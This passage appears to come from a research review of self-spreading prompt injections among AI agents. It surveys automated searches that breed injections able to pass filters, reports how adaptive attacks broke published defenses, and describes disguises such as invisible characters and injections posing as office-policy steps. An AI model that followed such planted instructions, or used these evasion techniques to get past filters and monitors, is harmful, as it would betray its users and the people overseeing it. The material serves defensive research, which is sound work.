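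Zha and Wang claim a formal proof for another defense of this kind. They describe persistent spread as three steps: an agent writes untrusted text to a file, later reads the file back into a model's context, and then takes a high-risk action. Their defense labels stored text that came from an untrusted source, blocks the model from reading that text back, and reduces the agent's powers when the agent has to read outside material. These rules depend on where text came from and when the agent reads it, so rewording the text doesn't help an attacker. The theorem covers spread through files and holds only if the labels stay attached as agents rewrite and summarize. CaMeL, another design, prevents untrusted text from changing the agent's plan.

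Such defenses remove one of the conditions for selection. Variants may still differ in wording and pass the difference on, but a better disguise no longer leads to more copies. Suppose that half of all hosts have a control that stops 90% of copies, disguised or not. In the earlier model, the plain variant's R falls from 1.5 to 0.825 and the evasive variant's from 1.2 to 0.66. Both die out, and the evasive variant's R is still 20% lower than the plain variant's, as it was with no defense.

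Other features might help a self-propagating prompt get past defenses that do not depend on recognition. Iliopoulos and colleagues discuss application white-listing, which lets only approved programs run and so does not have to recognize malicious ones. They note that it typically covered only executable files, which left out malicious macros in documents. The CodeRed family of worms got around it without using a file, by attacking an approved program in memory over the network. Similarly, a prompt could spread through an agent's permitted actions, or among hosts that lack the control.

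### Where the replies conflict

Critics can't simply add these arguments together. Those who argue that disguise makes a prompt spread less accept that variants can differ in how well they spread, which is what selection requires, but they expect selection to work against evasion. Those who argue that evasion is written by people deny that copies evolve unaided at all. Human authorship also weakens the argument that disguise reduces spread, because people are best placed to discard rewordings that don't work.

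Training relies more on recognition than isolation does. It can keep defenders ahead only if models learn to resist attacks they haven't seen, while isolation is designed for cases where they fail to. OpenAI uses both, which makes sense in a product because training reduces the number of successful attacks and isolation limits the damage from the rest. But the two affect selection differently, because under training, prompts still gain an advantage from any wording that gets past the model's refusals.

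The third premise of the selection view also allows people and automated searches to supply the variants, so the view doesn't require copies to evolve without authors. The table compares the view's predictions on five points with those of its critics. Not every critic holds every position in the right-hand column.

| Point of disagreement | The selection view predicts | Its critics predict |
|---|---|---|
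| Are evasive variants within reach of search? | Automated searches find prompts that pass a filter and still work on the host. | Searches find few prompts that pass, and most of those no longer work. |
| Can defenders keep ahead? | Attack success falls after an update and rises again as attackers adapt. | Attack success keeps falling from one release to the next, even for attackers whose methods were not in the training. |
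| Where does variation come from? | Authors and searches supply evasive variants, and hosts may add some by altering text as they copy it. | Evasive variants appear when people write them. Prompts without an active author stay the same or stop working. |
| What does evasion cost? | Evasive variants keep enough of their ability to spread for R to stay above 1. | Disguise weakens copying or the payload so much that evasive variants die out or do little harm. |
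| What does isolation favor? | Prompts that spread through permitted actions or among unprotected hosts leave more copies. | Better disguise brings no advantage, and plain and disguised prompts decline together. |

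## How automated search breeds prompts that pass a filter

The selection view depends on whether automated searches can find evasive prompts that work and on how many attempts they need. If a search gets past a filter after a few dozen rewrites, evasive variants differ little from ordinary prompts, and a prompt that changes as it circulates might also become evasive. If a search needs millions of attempts, only a determined author is likely to find such a variant.

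### The attack loop

Most adaptive attacks follow the same loop, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide into four steps:

- **Propose.** The attacker writes one or more candidate texts.
- **Score.** The attacker tries them on the defended system and rates the results.
- **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
- **Update.** The attacker adjusts the method of writing candidates so that the next batch builds on what worked.

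The attacker can be a program or a person typing into a web form. In a genetic search, the best prompts in a population become parents, and altered copies of them make up the next generation. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred their self-propagating prompts with this kind of search.

Early genetic searches looked for jailbreaks, texts that a user writes to make a model break its own rules. In 2023, AutoDAN applied a genetic algorithm to jailbreak prompts, and GPTFuzzer mutated human-written templates, an approach borrowed from software testing. Rainbow Teaming (2024) added an archive, a grid with one cell for each kind of attack. The search keeps the best prompt for each cell, even if prompts in other cells score higher. Without an archive, a population tends to fill up with near-copies of its best member, and a defense that blocks one of them may block them all.

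Nasr and colleagues built a program that keeps an archive of candidate prompts, sorted by length and diversity, and uses a language model to rewrite them. In each round, the program gives Gemini 2.5 Pro some of the best earlier attempts and some random ones, along with their scores, the target's responses and a description of the attacker's goal. Gemini writes eight new candidates, and the program plants them in material that the target agent reads.

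Another model, the critic, then scores each attempt from 1 to 10. The researchers added it because recording only success or failure doesn't show how close a failed attempt came, which leaves the search little better than random guessing. When the target had a filter, the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, each testing one candidate on the target.

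Nasr and colleagues also tried a simple search with a single pool of candidates. The search with an archive did better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of genetic algorithm has a large effect.

### Three generations of a search

The numbers in this example are invented. A filter gives each text a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and blocks it at 50 or above. The attacker has a private copy of the host with the filter switched off and uses it to measure how often the host obeys each text. The search then computes

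search score = (100 − suspicion) × share of trials in which the host obeys

Each generation has four versions, and the two with the highest scores become parents.

| Version | Made from | Suspicion | Host obeys | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | – | 95 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 1B | – | 80 | 80% | 16 |
| 1C | – | 90 | 70% | 7 |
| 1D | – | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| 2A | 1B | 65 | 70% | 24.5 |
| 2B | 1B | 85 | 90% | 13.5 |
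| 2C | 1C | 70 | 60% | 18 |
| 2D | 1C | 92 | 80% | 6.4 |
| 3A | 2A | 45 | 60% | 33 |
| 3B | 2A | 60 | 80% | 32 |
| 3C | 2A and 2C | 55 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 3D | 2C | 80 | 70% | 14 |

In the first generation, 1A works best on an unprotected host, but the search drops it because it is too conspicuous. The search also drops 1D, the only version that passes the filter, because it has no effect on the host. Version 3A is the first that both passes the filter and works, though the host obeys it less often than it obeys 1B, its ancestor. Version 3B scores almost as high, but the filter still blocks it.

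The filter would also have blocked 2A, the parent of 3A. 2A became a parent only because the search scored it higher than 1B for coming closer to passing.

### How many attempts real searches need

The genetic search by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 13 queries to find a working injection against an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Putting one of four detectors in front of the agent raised the median to between 21 and 46 queries, depending on the detector, or three to six rounds of eight candidates. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, with a median of 58 queries without a detector and between 45 and 82 with one.

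These medians understate the difficulty because they leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. In the worst of the eight combinations, that was about half the scenarios. In most scenarios, though, the search found an evasive wording, usually within about a hundred rewrites. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attempts, which mostly reused known disguises such as fake system logs, encodings and other languages.

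In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their search much less information. It receives only how often each candidate succeeds, not the agent's output or which defense is active. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why some did better, and writes one new candidate at a time. The default limit is six candidates per goal, but the researchers test each one on every user task in which the agent would read the planted text, so six candidates can mean more than a hundred runs of the agent.

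The detector PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack to zero, but an automated search succeeded in 26.0% of test cases after trying two candidates per goal. The rate rose to 28.0% after six candidates and 30.8% after twelve, so most of the gain came from the first two. The search had an advantage because it started from attacks that other researchers had published.

Other searches have taken much longer. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used a program to try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's hidden instructions. The program wrote ten attacks per round, carried the five best forward, and ran for up to 500 rounds. Every defense that relied on a model's judgment eventually failed, the first in round 39 (after about 390 attacks) and the last in round 277 (after about 2,770). Several of the researchers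 work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defenses.

In each of these runs, the best score stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. The jump is partly a product of the scoring, which gave 0.30 for each secret. If a chatbot reveals all three secrets at once, the score rises straight to 0.9, even if the attacks had been improving gradually. The successful attacks may also have been far from anything the search had tried, but the jump alone doesn't show that.

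Several searches from 2026 differ mainly in how they produce the next candidate. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a fairly traditional genetic algorithm for jailbreaks, with a population of ten. The algorithm raises the mutation rate (to at most 0.3) after three generations without improvement and lowers it (to no less than 0.1) when the attacks improve. *EvoFlint* (2026) evolves strategies for whole conversations. For many of its mutations, a language model reads the full transcript of the parent strategy's attempt and identifies where it went wrong. Summaries work less well because they omit the wording that reveals the cause.

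*T-MAP* (2026) also has a model diagnose earlier successes and failures before it writes a mutant. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits the program that generates the attacks, so one edit can change a whole family of them. The agent keeps or reverts each edit according to the score.

### Learning from rewards and from gradients

OpenAI trained its automated attacker with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights after each batch of attacks to make those that earned more reward more likely. The trained attacker can then write new attacks without starting the search again.

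The difficulty is that early attempts nearly always fail. If every attack in a batch earns zero, the training has no reason to favor any of them. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, address this with a model that compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is better. The reward is

R = α × success + β × user's task completed + γ × probability of being better

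where α, β and γ are weights. The last term can differ between two attacks that both failed. The comparison model never sees inside the target and judges only from the wording and the context.

With a budget of 260 queries per case, this method succeeded in 36.57% of banking cases against GPT-5-nano, compared with 13.9% for a genetic search. The methods performed almost equally on two small open models. Nasr and colleagues had not released their code, so Chen and colleagues rebuilt the genetic search from its description. A poor reconstruction could explain some of the gap.

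Gradient methods need the most access, because they use the target model's own weights. A gradient shows how the output would change if the input changed very slightly. This is harder to use on text than on images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but can't change a word by a tiny amount. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to guess which token swaps will help, then tests them. Nasr and colleagues say it usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of 20 tokens. They consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

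Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found further problems when they used GCG against agents. A string can break into different tokens once it is inside the full prompt, so they had to discard candidates whose tokens changed. The exact command they wanted the agent to issue was long and easy to get wrong, so they instead optimized for a sentence in which the agent agrees to act, though an agent can agree and then issue the wrong command.

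On the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts. A search that only queried the model, with a second model rating the responses, succeeded in 45.2%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's instability at practical compute budgets.

Better algorithms may make gradients more useful. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that rewrote gradient attacks over 100 experiments, mostly by recombining earlier methods and adjusting their settings. The best attack made a model trained to resist injection print a fixed word in every test case, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The attack required full access to the model, and printing one word is much easier than getting an agent to issue a correct command.

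### Survival without a scorer

A prompt in circulation has no critic to reward it for coming close to passing the filter. In the invented example, suppose that half of all hosts have the filter. Version 1B would compromise 40% of the hosts it reached, because the filter blocks it on half of them and 80% of the others obey. Version 2A would compromise only 35%, and 3A, which passes everywhere, would compromise 60%. Because 2A spreads less than 1B, it would tend to die out before it could lead to 3A.

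The result changes if companies use different filters. Suppose that a third of hosts have no filter, a third block texts at a suspicion score of 70 and a third block them at 50. The three versions would then take over 27%, 47% and 60% of hosts, so each step toward evasion would help the prompt spread. A mix of strict and lenient filters could therefore push a circulating prompt toward evasion where one uniform filter would not.

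An automated search can also succeed without partial credit for near misses. Chen and colleagues tested their attacker without the comparison model or any training, so that it only wrote many attacks and kept the best by outcome. Against GPT-4.1-nano, an easy target, success fell only from 97.69% to 90.51%. Against GPT-5-nano, a harder one, it fell from 36.57% to 17.36%, which suggests that partial credit helps most when success is rare.

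The search by Ma and colleagues comes closest to selection by survival, since it uses only the number of times a candidate succeeded. When the researchers added the reasons each attempt had failed and the filter's scores, success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because the rewrites passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent. However, the language model that rewrote the prompts had instructions describing the main families of defenses and the disguises each tends to miss. A host that alters a prompt by accident has no such guidance and no reason to prefer changes that hide it.

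Searches can also fail hundreds of times without losing anything, whereas a circulating copy that fails is gone, and the filter that stopped it may have saved a sample for the filter's maker. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, measured how well attacks do without retries. They tested five existing search methods, including T-MAP and AutoRISE, and their own method against the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In their method, an AI agent must state why an attack should work before testing it. They then froze what each method had learned and allowed it one attempt at each new case, with no feedback.

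Their own method succeeded in 47.0% of new cases on average, after at most 100 preparation queries per setting. The best of the other methods, AutoRISE, reached 32.8%. The methods used different language models to generate attacks during preparation, which may explain part of the difference. In the one scenario with only injections planted in outside material, their method averaged about 23% and the older methods between 1% and 6%.

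Attacks that came with the benchmarks, replayed without any search, succeeded about 37% of the time on average, more often than any of the five older methods. Those attacks had the advantage of belonging to the cases being tested. Even so, what a search learns on one set of cases can help little on the next. Success during a search is also a poor predictor of success on new cases. When Mao and colleagues removed a component that audits the findings, success during the search fell by less than two percentage points, but success on new cases fell by almost 18.

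Survival is in one respect a better test than any scorer, because a prompt that is still spreading among filtered hosts must have got past their filters. A search optimizes whatever its scorer measures, which may not be what the attacker wants. One of the attackers that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. Deep and colleagues report that a filter on the chatbot's output allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the filter blocked text copied from the hidden instructions, and the scorer checked only for word-for-word copies of the secrets and instructions. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the scorer would have counted the attack as a failure, so the search was not rewarded for finding attacks of that kind.

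An automated search keeps the attacker's goal fixed, but a circulating prompt is selected only for how well it spreads, so it can lose its payload. An outbreak also makes far more attempts than a search. The model with two variants produced hundreds of thousands of infections, while the search by Nasr and colleagues was limited to 800 queries per scenario. If hosts copy the text exactly, however, all those infections test the same wording.

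The searches are therefore better evidence about what a prompt's author can do by testing in private than about how prompts would evolve unaided. Two of the detectors that Ma and colleagues tested, from Meta and Protect AI, are on the public model-sharing site Hugging Face, so an author can run a search against an exact copy of the filter without alerting its maker.

The attacker also needs access to the model that the hosts run. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimized on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks that Chen and colleagues optimized on GPT-5-nano, then reused with the same goal on other models, succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many companies sell access to their models, so an attacker can usually search against the right one. But a self-propagating prompt may have to pass between hosts that run different models,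 and wording tuned to one model could fail on the next.

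## What adaptive attackers did to published defenses

Since early 2025, researchers have run adaptive attacks against most of the defenses that developers commonly add to agents, and have gotten past nearly all of those that depend on recognizing an attack. It is less clear how much this would help a self-propagating prompt, since most of these attackers had hundreds of tries.

### Eight defenses on two small agents

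*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on 100 cases. Half the injections were meant to make the agent do direct harm, such as moving money, and half were meant to steal data. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B.

Three of the defenses were detectors. Four changed what the model read by adding a warning to ignore outside commands, putting delimiters around outside text, repeating the user's request after that text, or replacing the text with a paraphrase. The last retrained the model on examples of resisting injections.

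With no defense, ordinary injections succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. Retraining cut the Vicuna figure to 12%. The researchers then added a string to each injection, using the weights of both the agent and the detector to optimize the string against the particular defense. Success rose above 50% against all eight defenses on the Vicuna agent and the six they tried on the Llama agent.

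Perplexity filtering flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that gradient methods usually produce. The filter caught 65% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but only 1% after the researchers switched to a method that produces more natural text. The switch raised the attack success rate against the filtered Vicuna agent from 24% to 76%.

Two other findings matter for self-propagating prompts. A string usually worked best against the defense it was optimized for, and the strongest defenses were much more vulnerable to strings optimized for them than to strings optimized for other defenses. The strings also controlled only the agent's next action. Data theft takes two actions, so on average the strings succeeded in 68% of thefts on the Vicuna agent and 57% on the Llama agent, compared with about 90% of direct-harm cases. A self-propagating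 prompt may also need several actions in a row.

### Twelve defenses and stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop jailbreaks. They used genetic search, reinforcement learning, gradient-based methods and a competition for human attackers. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

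They tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office and travel tasks. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attack succeeded. The static attack used a single template, while the search could try up to 800 texts per scenario and succeeded if any one of them worked.

| Defense | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
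|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. The Protect AI figures leave out some attacks that its detector made impossible by redacting the data the attacker wanted.

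**Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters and tells the model to pay special attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so the model doesn't lose track of it. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the 1% came from a model its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the success rate of even static attacks by only two percentage points.

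Both defenses are designed for injections that distract the model from the user's task. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and stressing the user's task doesn't help against that. A third prompting defense, RPO, uses an optimized prompt to stop jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time, and gradient-based attacks beat it 96% of the time.

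**Training on known attacks.** StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore injections by using examples of them. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which the search raised to 96%. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, and succeeded in every case tested. Most of the successful attacks on these defenses imitated system-level instructions. Circuit Breakers, which applies a similar idea to jailbreaks, failed 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks did not protect models from new ones.

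**Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and Google's Model Armor is a proprietary filter. Many of the attacks that got past them read like routine office notes, such as a note about a company policy that required one more step. A detector that lacks the context can't flag such a note without also flagging many real ones. PIGuard was the hardest to bypass, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

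**Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Its developers reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. The attackers trained a model to write text that let the separate model still repeat the key but redefined the agent's task. This text got past the defense every time.

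MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a request to summarize in place of the user's task. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, those actions must have come from the outside text. Like the emulation that antivirus scanners used, this can miss an attack that stays inactive during the test. Given full knowledge of MELON, the search soon found injections that act only during the real task, and it succeeded in 95% of scenarios on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Without that knowledge, it still succeeded in 76%, because it found by chance texts that worked in only one of the two runs.

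### Attacks written by people

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, but they didn't know whether a defense was in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching, 69 against MELON and 123 against filters in the strictest setting.

The competition and the genetic search had 29 scenarios in common. The genetic search succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. At least one person succeeded in each scenario.

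Most individual submissions failed, however. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON reduced the share that succeeded from 2.7% to 0.3%, and prompt sandwiching reduced it from 4.4% to 3.0%. The share rose from 2.9% to 4.8% with Protect AI, from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard and from 28.8% to 43.7% with spotlighting. These increases suggest that the three defenses did little to hinder attackers. They don't show that the defenses made the agent weaker, because each comparison used a single scenario, and the number and skill of the people who attacked each version may have differed.

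### Guardrails and simple disguises

An attacker may not need a search. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025), Hackett, Birch and colleagues applied ready-made disguises to 476 known injections and ran them through five detectors, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield. (A sixth, from Nvidia, covers only jailbreaks.) Twelve of the disguises changed characters, for example by swapping letters for lookalikes or hiding the text in invisible characters. Eight others replaced or misspelled the words that most influenced the detector.

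The table shows the average share of injections that each detector labeled harmless.

| Detector | No disguise | Changed characters | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% |

The first column matters because the study counts a disguised text as an evasion whenever it gets past the detector, even if the detector would have missed the original. More than half of Azure's 72% may come from injections that would have passed undisguised, but nearly all the evasion of Meta's detector came from the changed characters.

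The detectors also have different weaknesses. Meta's detector caught almost all the injections with changed words, while the second version of Protect AI's caught most of those with changed characters, so a prompt disguised to get past one could easily fail against the other. But one method, which hides text in invisible characters attached to an emoji, got past every detector every time.

Azure returns only a verdict, with no score to guide an attacker. Hackett and colleagues used the second Protect AI detector to find which words to change, then tried the altered prompts on Azure. This modestly helped seven of the eight word-changing methods, and the best result rose from 70% to 73%.

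Four of the five researchers work for Mindgard, an AI security company. The team told the vendors about the weaknesses before publishing, so the vendors may since have fixed some of them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rigorously measure how well the disguised injections still worked on a model.

### The output filter that held

The test by Deep and colleagues, in which a program tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot, covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. None of the defended versions gave up everything in the first 25 rounds. Over longer runs, the defenses that relied on a model's judgment broke in this order:

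- **Round 39:** a list of blocked patterns combined with a model that screened the input
- **Round 49:** written security rules
- **Round 84:** delimiters around the user's text
- **Round 247:** instructions that gave the developer's rules priority over the user's
- **Round 277:** security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt

A test that stopped after 25 rounds would have been misleading, because by then the defense that lasted longest had leaked in only 0.4% of attacks, and never more than a fragment.

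Only the two configurations with an output filter withstood the attacks. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply repeating part of the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues tested each of these configurations in three runs of 500 rounds and saw no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks each come to 30,000.

The filter checks replies for a short list of secrets that the defender knows in advance, so it doesn't have to recognize an attack. An attacker who persuades the model to reveal a secret still has to get the reply past the filter's code. But the result covers only exact copies of the secrets, since neither the filter nor the scoring would have caught an encoded one.

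A defender can't list self-propagating prompts in advance in the same way. The closest equivalent is Cohen and colleagues' detector, which looks for drafts that repeat incoming mail. If such checks became common, they would favor prompts that make the host disguise its output in a form the next host can still interpret.

### Later tests

Other researchers have since found similar weaknesses with less access. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes attacks on an agent running the small open model Qwen3-4B, in which the attacker could see only the outcome of each attempt. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all did well against static attacks, but adaptive ones succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The paper attributes these failures to training examples that cover too few kinds of attack and to defenses that judge a piece of text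 by itself rather than checking whether the agent's action serves the user's task.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* summarizes results from Jia and colleagues, who easily broke a detector called Attention Tracker. The detector had separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but it missed 69% of attacks on a different set, and all of them once the attackers inserted separator tokens.

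*AttackEval* (2026) compares ten kinds of injection against four levels of defense. Attacks that rely on the structure of the text quickly lost their effect as defenses got stronger, while those that try to influence the model's behavior remained more effective. This is one of the few direct signs that stronger defenses change which kind of attack works best. The test didn't involve prompts copying themselves, so it can't show whether the more successful kinds would also spread.

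Progent, a defense that checks each action an agent proposes against a set of permissions, survived an adaptive test. In the *Adaptive Evaluation* experiment, it cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence, because *Adaptive Evaluation* tested one small model and one handwritten attack, and a proper search might have found a better one.

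### Were the attackers too strong?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They gave their search the detectors' confidence scores. Zhan and colleagues used the models' weights. A defender could reasonably object that few real attackers have this much computing power and access.

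Some of the results don't depend on detailed access to the defense. The character disguises needed no feedback, the search beat MELON in most scenarios without information about how MELON worked, and the attacks on Qwen3-4B used only the outcomes of attempts. An attacker can also download several of the detectors and read their scores. The limit of 800 attempts was not especially high, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

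A more serious objection is that most of these studies tested one defense at a time, while a company might use several. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also got past combined guardrails, but they give no success rates for the combinations. When Deep and colleagues combined every defense except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the attacker never got a secret in 500 rounds. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30. The same kinds of defense had each leaked nearly everything when used alone.

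*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) found a larger benefit from combining detectors. An adaptive attack reduced one detector's catch rate from 100% to zero, but the full set of detectors caught all 20 of the same texts. The attacker had adapted to only that one detector, so the result doesn't show how the full set would perform if someone targeted all of it. The test was also very small, and Munirathinam develops the software. Another detector in the paper went from catching 19 of 20 attacks to catching none.

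The rates are also a poor basis for ranking the defenses, because the attacks had different goals. Attacks on StruQ had to make the model produce a phrase, those on PIGuard had to make an agent take a specific action, and those on Data Sentinel had to change the task a model was doing. Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense, and they warn against comparing the results. They left out designs such as CaMeL, in which outside text can't change the agent's plan, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the scenarios. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well isolation works.

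### What an attacker can do in one try

Attackers can succeed much more often when they can retry. *Adaptive Evaluation* cites figures from Anthropic for an automated attacker targeting its model Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others, and that retrying helps less in those situations.

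Attacks with small query budgets also rarely succeeded against a commercial model with its maker's defenses switched on. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gave a group of cooperating AI agents 25 queries per scenario against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The agents succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2.

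By contrast, in a separate set of 100 scenarios, the strongest attacker succeeded against each of three recent open models with no added defenses in at least 95 scenarios within 150 queries. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model's reluctance to do harm offered no protection. Forwarding a message can look just as harmless, so this test is more relevant to self-propagating prompts than one in which the agent has to steal something.

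For a prompt already in circulation, the success rate of a single attempt matters most. If each copy has a 4.7% chance of taking over the host it reaches, an infected host has to reach more than 21 uninfected ones to keep R above 1. At the 0.3% success rate that human attackers achieved against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the host would have to reach more than 330. Resending an unchanged copy also helps little, since the same defense receives the same text.

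An attacker who tests in private can avoid most of these failures. The success rate then depends on how many hosts resemble the one the attacker tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt works on 80% of hosts that have the defense it was optimized for and on 20% of those that don't, and that each infected host contacts two others. If 90% of hosts have that defense, R is about 1.5 and the prompt spreads, but if only 25% have it, R is 0.7 and the prompt dies out.

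Using different kinds of defense could slow the spread of a prompt that its author has optimized against one of them, because a change that gets past one defense may make the prompt easier for another to catch. Strict and lenient versions of the same filter don't have this effect, because the same disguise helps against all of them.

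## Whether models trained against automated attackers stay ahead

The defenses in these tests stayed the same while attackers worked on them. A company that builds its own model can respond with adversarial training, in which it searches for attacks that succeed, trains the model to resist them, and repeats the search on the new version. One round of training on known attacks did little to protect StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Critics of the selection view expect more from repeated rounds, in which the attacks improve along with the model.

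### Training on attacks that beat the last model

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0 and used the successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5. In the simulated scenarios, a user has mentioned a private detail, such as a passport number, and asks Gemini to summarize an email or a calendar event. Text planted in the email or event tells Gemini to send the detail to the attacker.

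The researchers used automated searches to optimize each text on one set of conversations, then tested the best single text on others. Their attack success rate is the share of new conversations in which the same wording works. This is closer to what a self-propagating prompt needs than the chance that at least one of several hundred wordings works. However, the user's request and the agent's tools stayed the same within each scenario.

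Shi and colleagues first ran three searches against eight add-on defenses for Gemini 2.0, including delimiters, paraphrasing and several classifiers. Texts optimized against the defense did at least as well as texts optimized without it in 16 of the 24 combinations, and worse in the other eight. They suspect that some defenses gave the search a poor signal without making the model any safer. If so, a failed adaptive attack can make a defense look better than it is.

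One of the most effective defenses was a warning, placed after the outside text, not to reveal private information. It limited TAP, one of the attack searches, to a 10.8% success rate. But it could also stop a user from sharing details with someone they trust.

To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers used successful attack texts as examples to generate many thousands more. They trained the model on these texts paired with responses in which Gemini did what the user asked and ignored the attacker, and they also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks on the email tool but none on the calendar tool. The table shows how often the best text from each search stole a passport number.

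| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

TAP and actor-critic generate prompts in ordinary language. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps the ones that make the theft more likely.

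Attack success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average, but TAP still found a text that worked in nearly every calendar conversation. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in those conversations to 6.2%, lower than with either the training or the warning alone.

Gemini 2.5 would have looked much safer than it was if the researchers had not searched for new attacks against it. They also replayed texts optimized against Gemini 2.0 in 1,799 test prompts, using tools left out of the training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

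### Training attacker and defender together

In December 2025, OpenAI used its automated attacker to update Atlas, its browser agent. In one attack, an email in the user's inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all Atlas users. It also plans to use attacks by outsiders in the same process. OpenAI's post is evidence that the company can respond quickly, but it doesn't show how much safer the agent became because it gives no attack success rates for the old and new versions.

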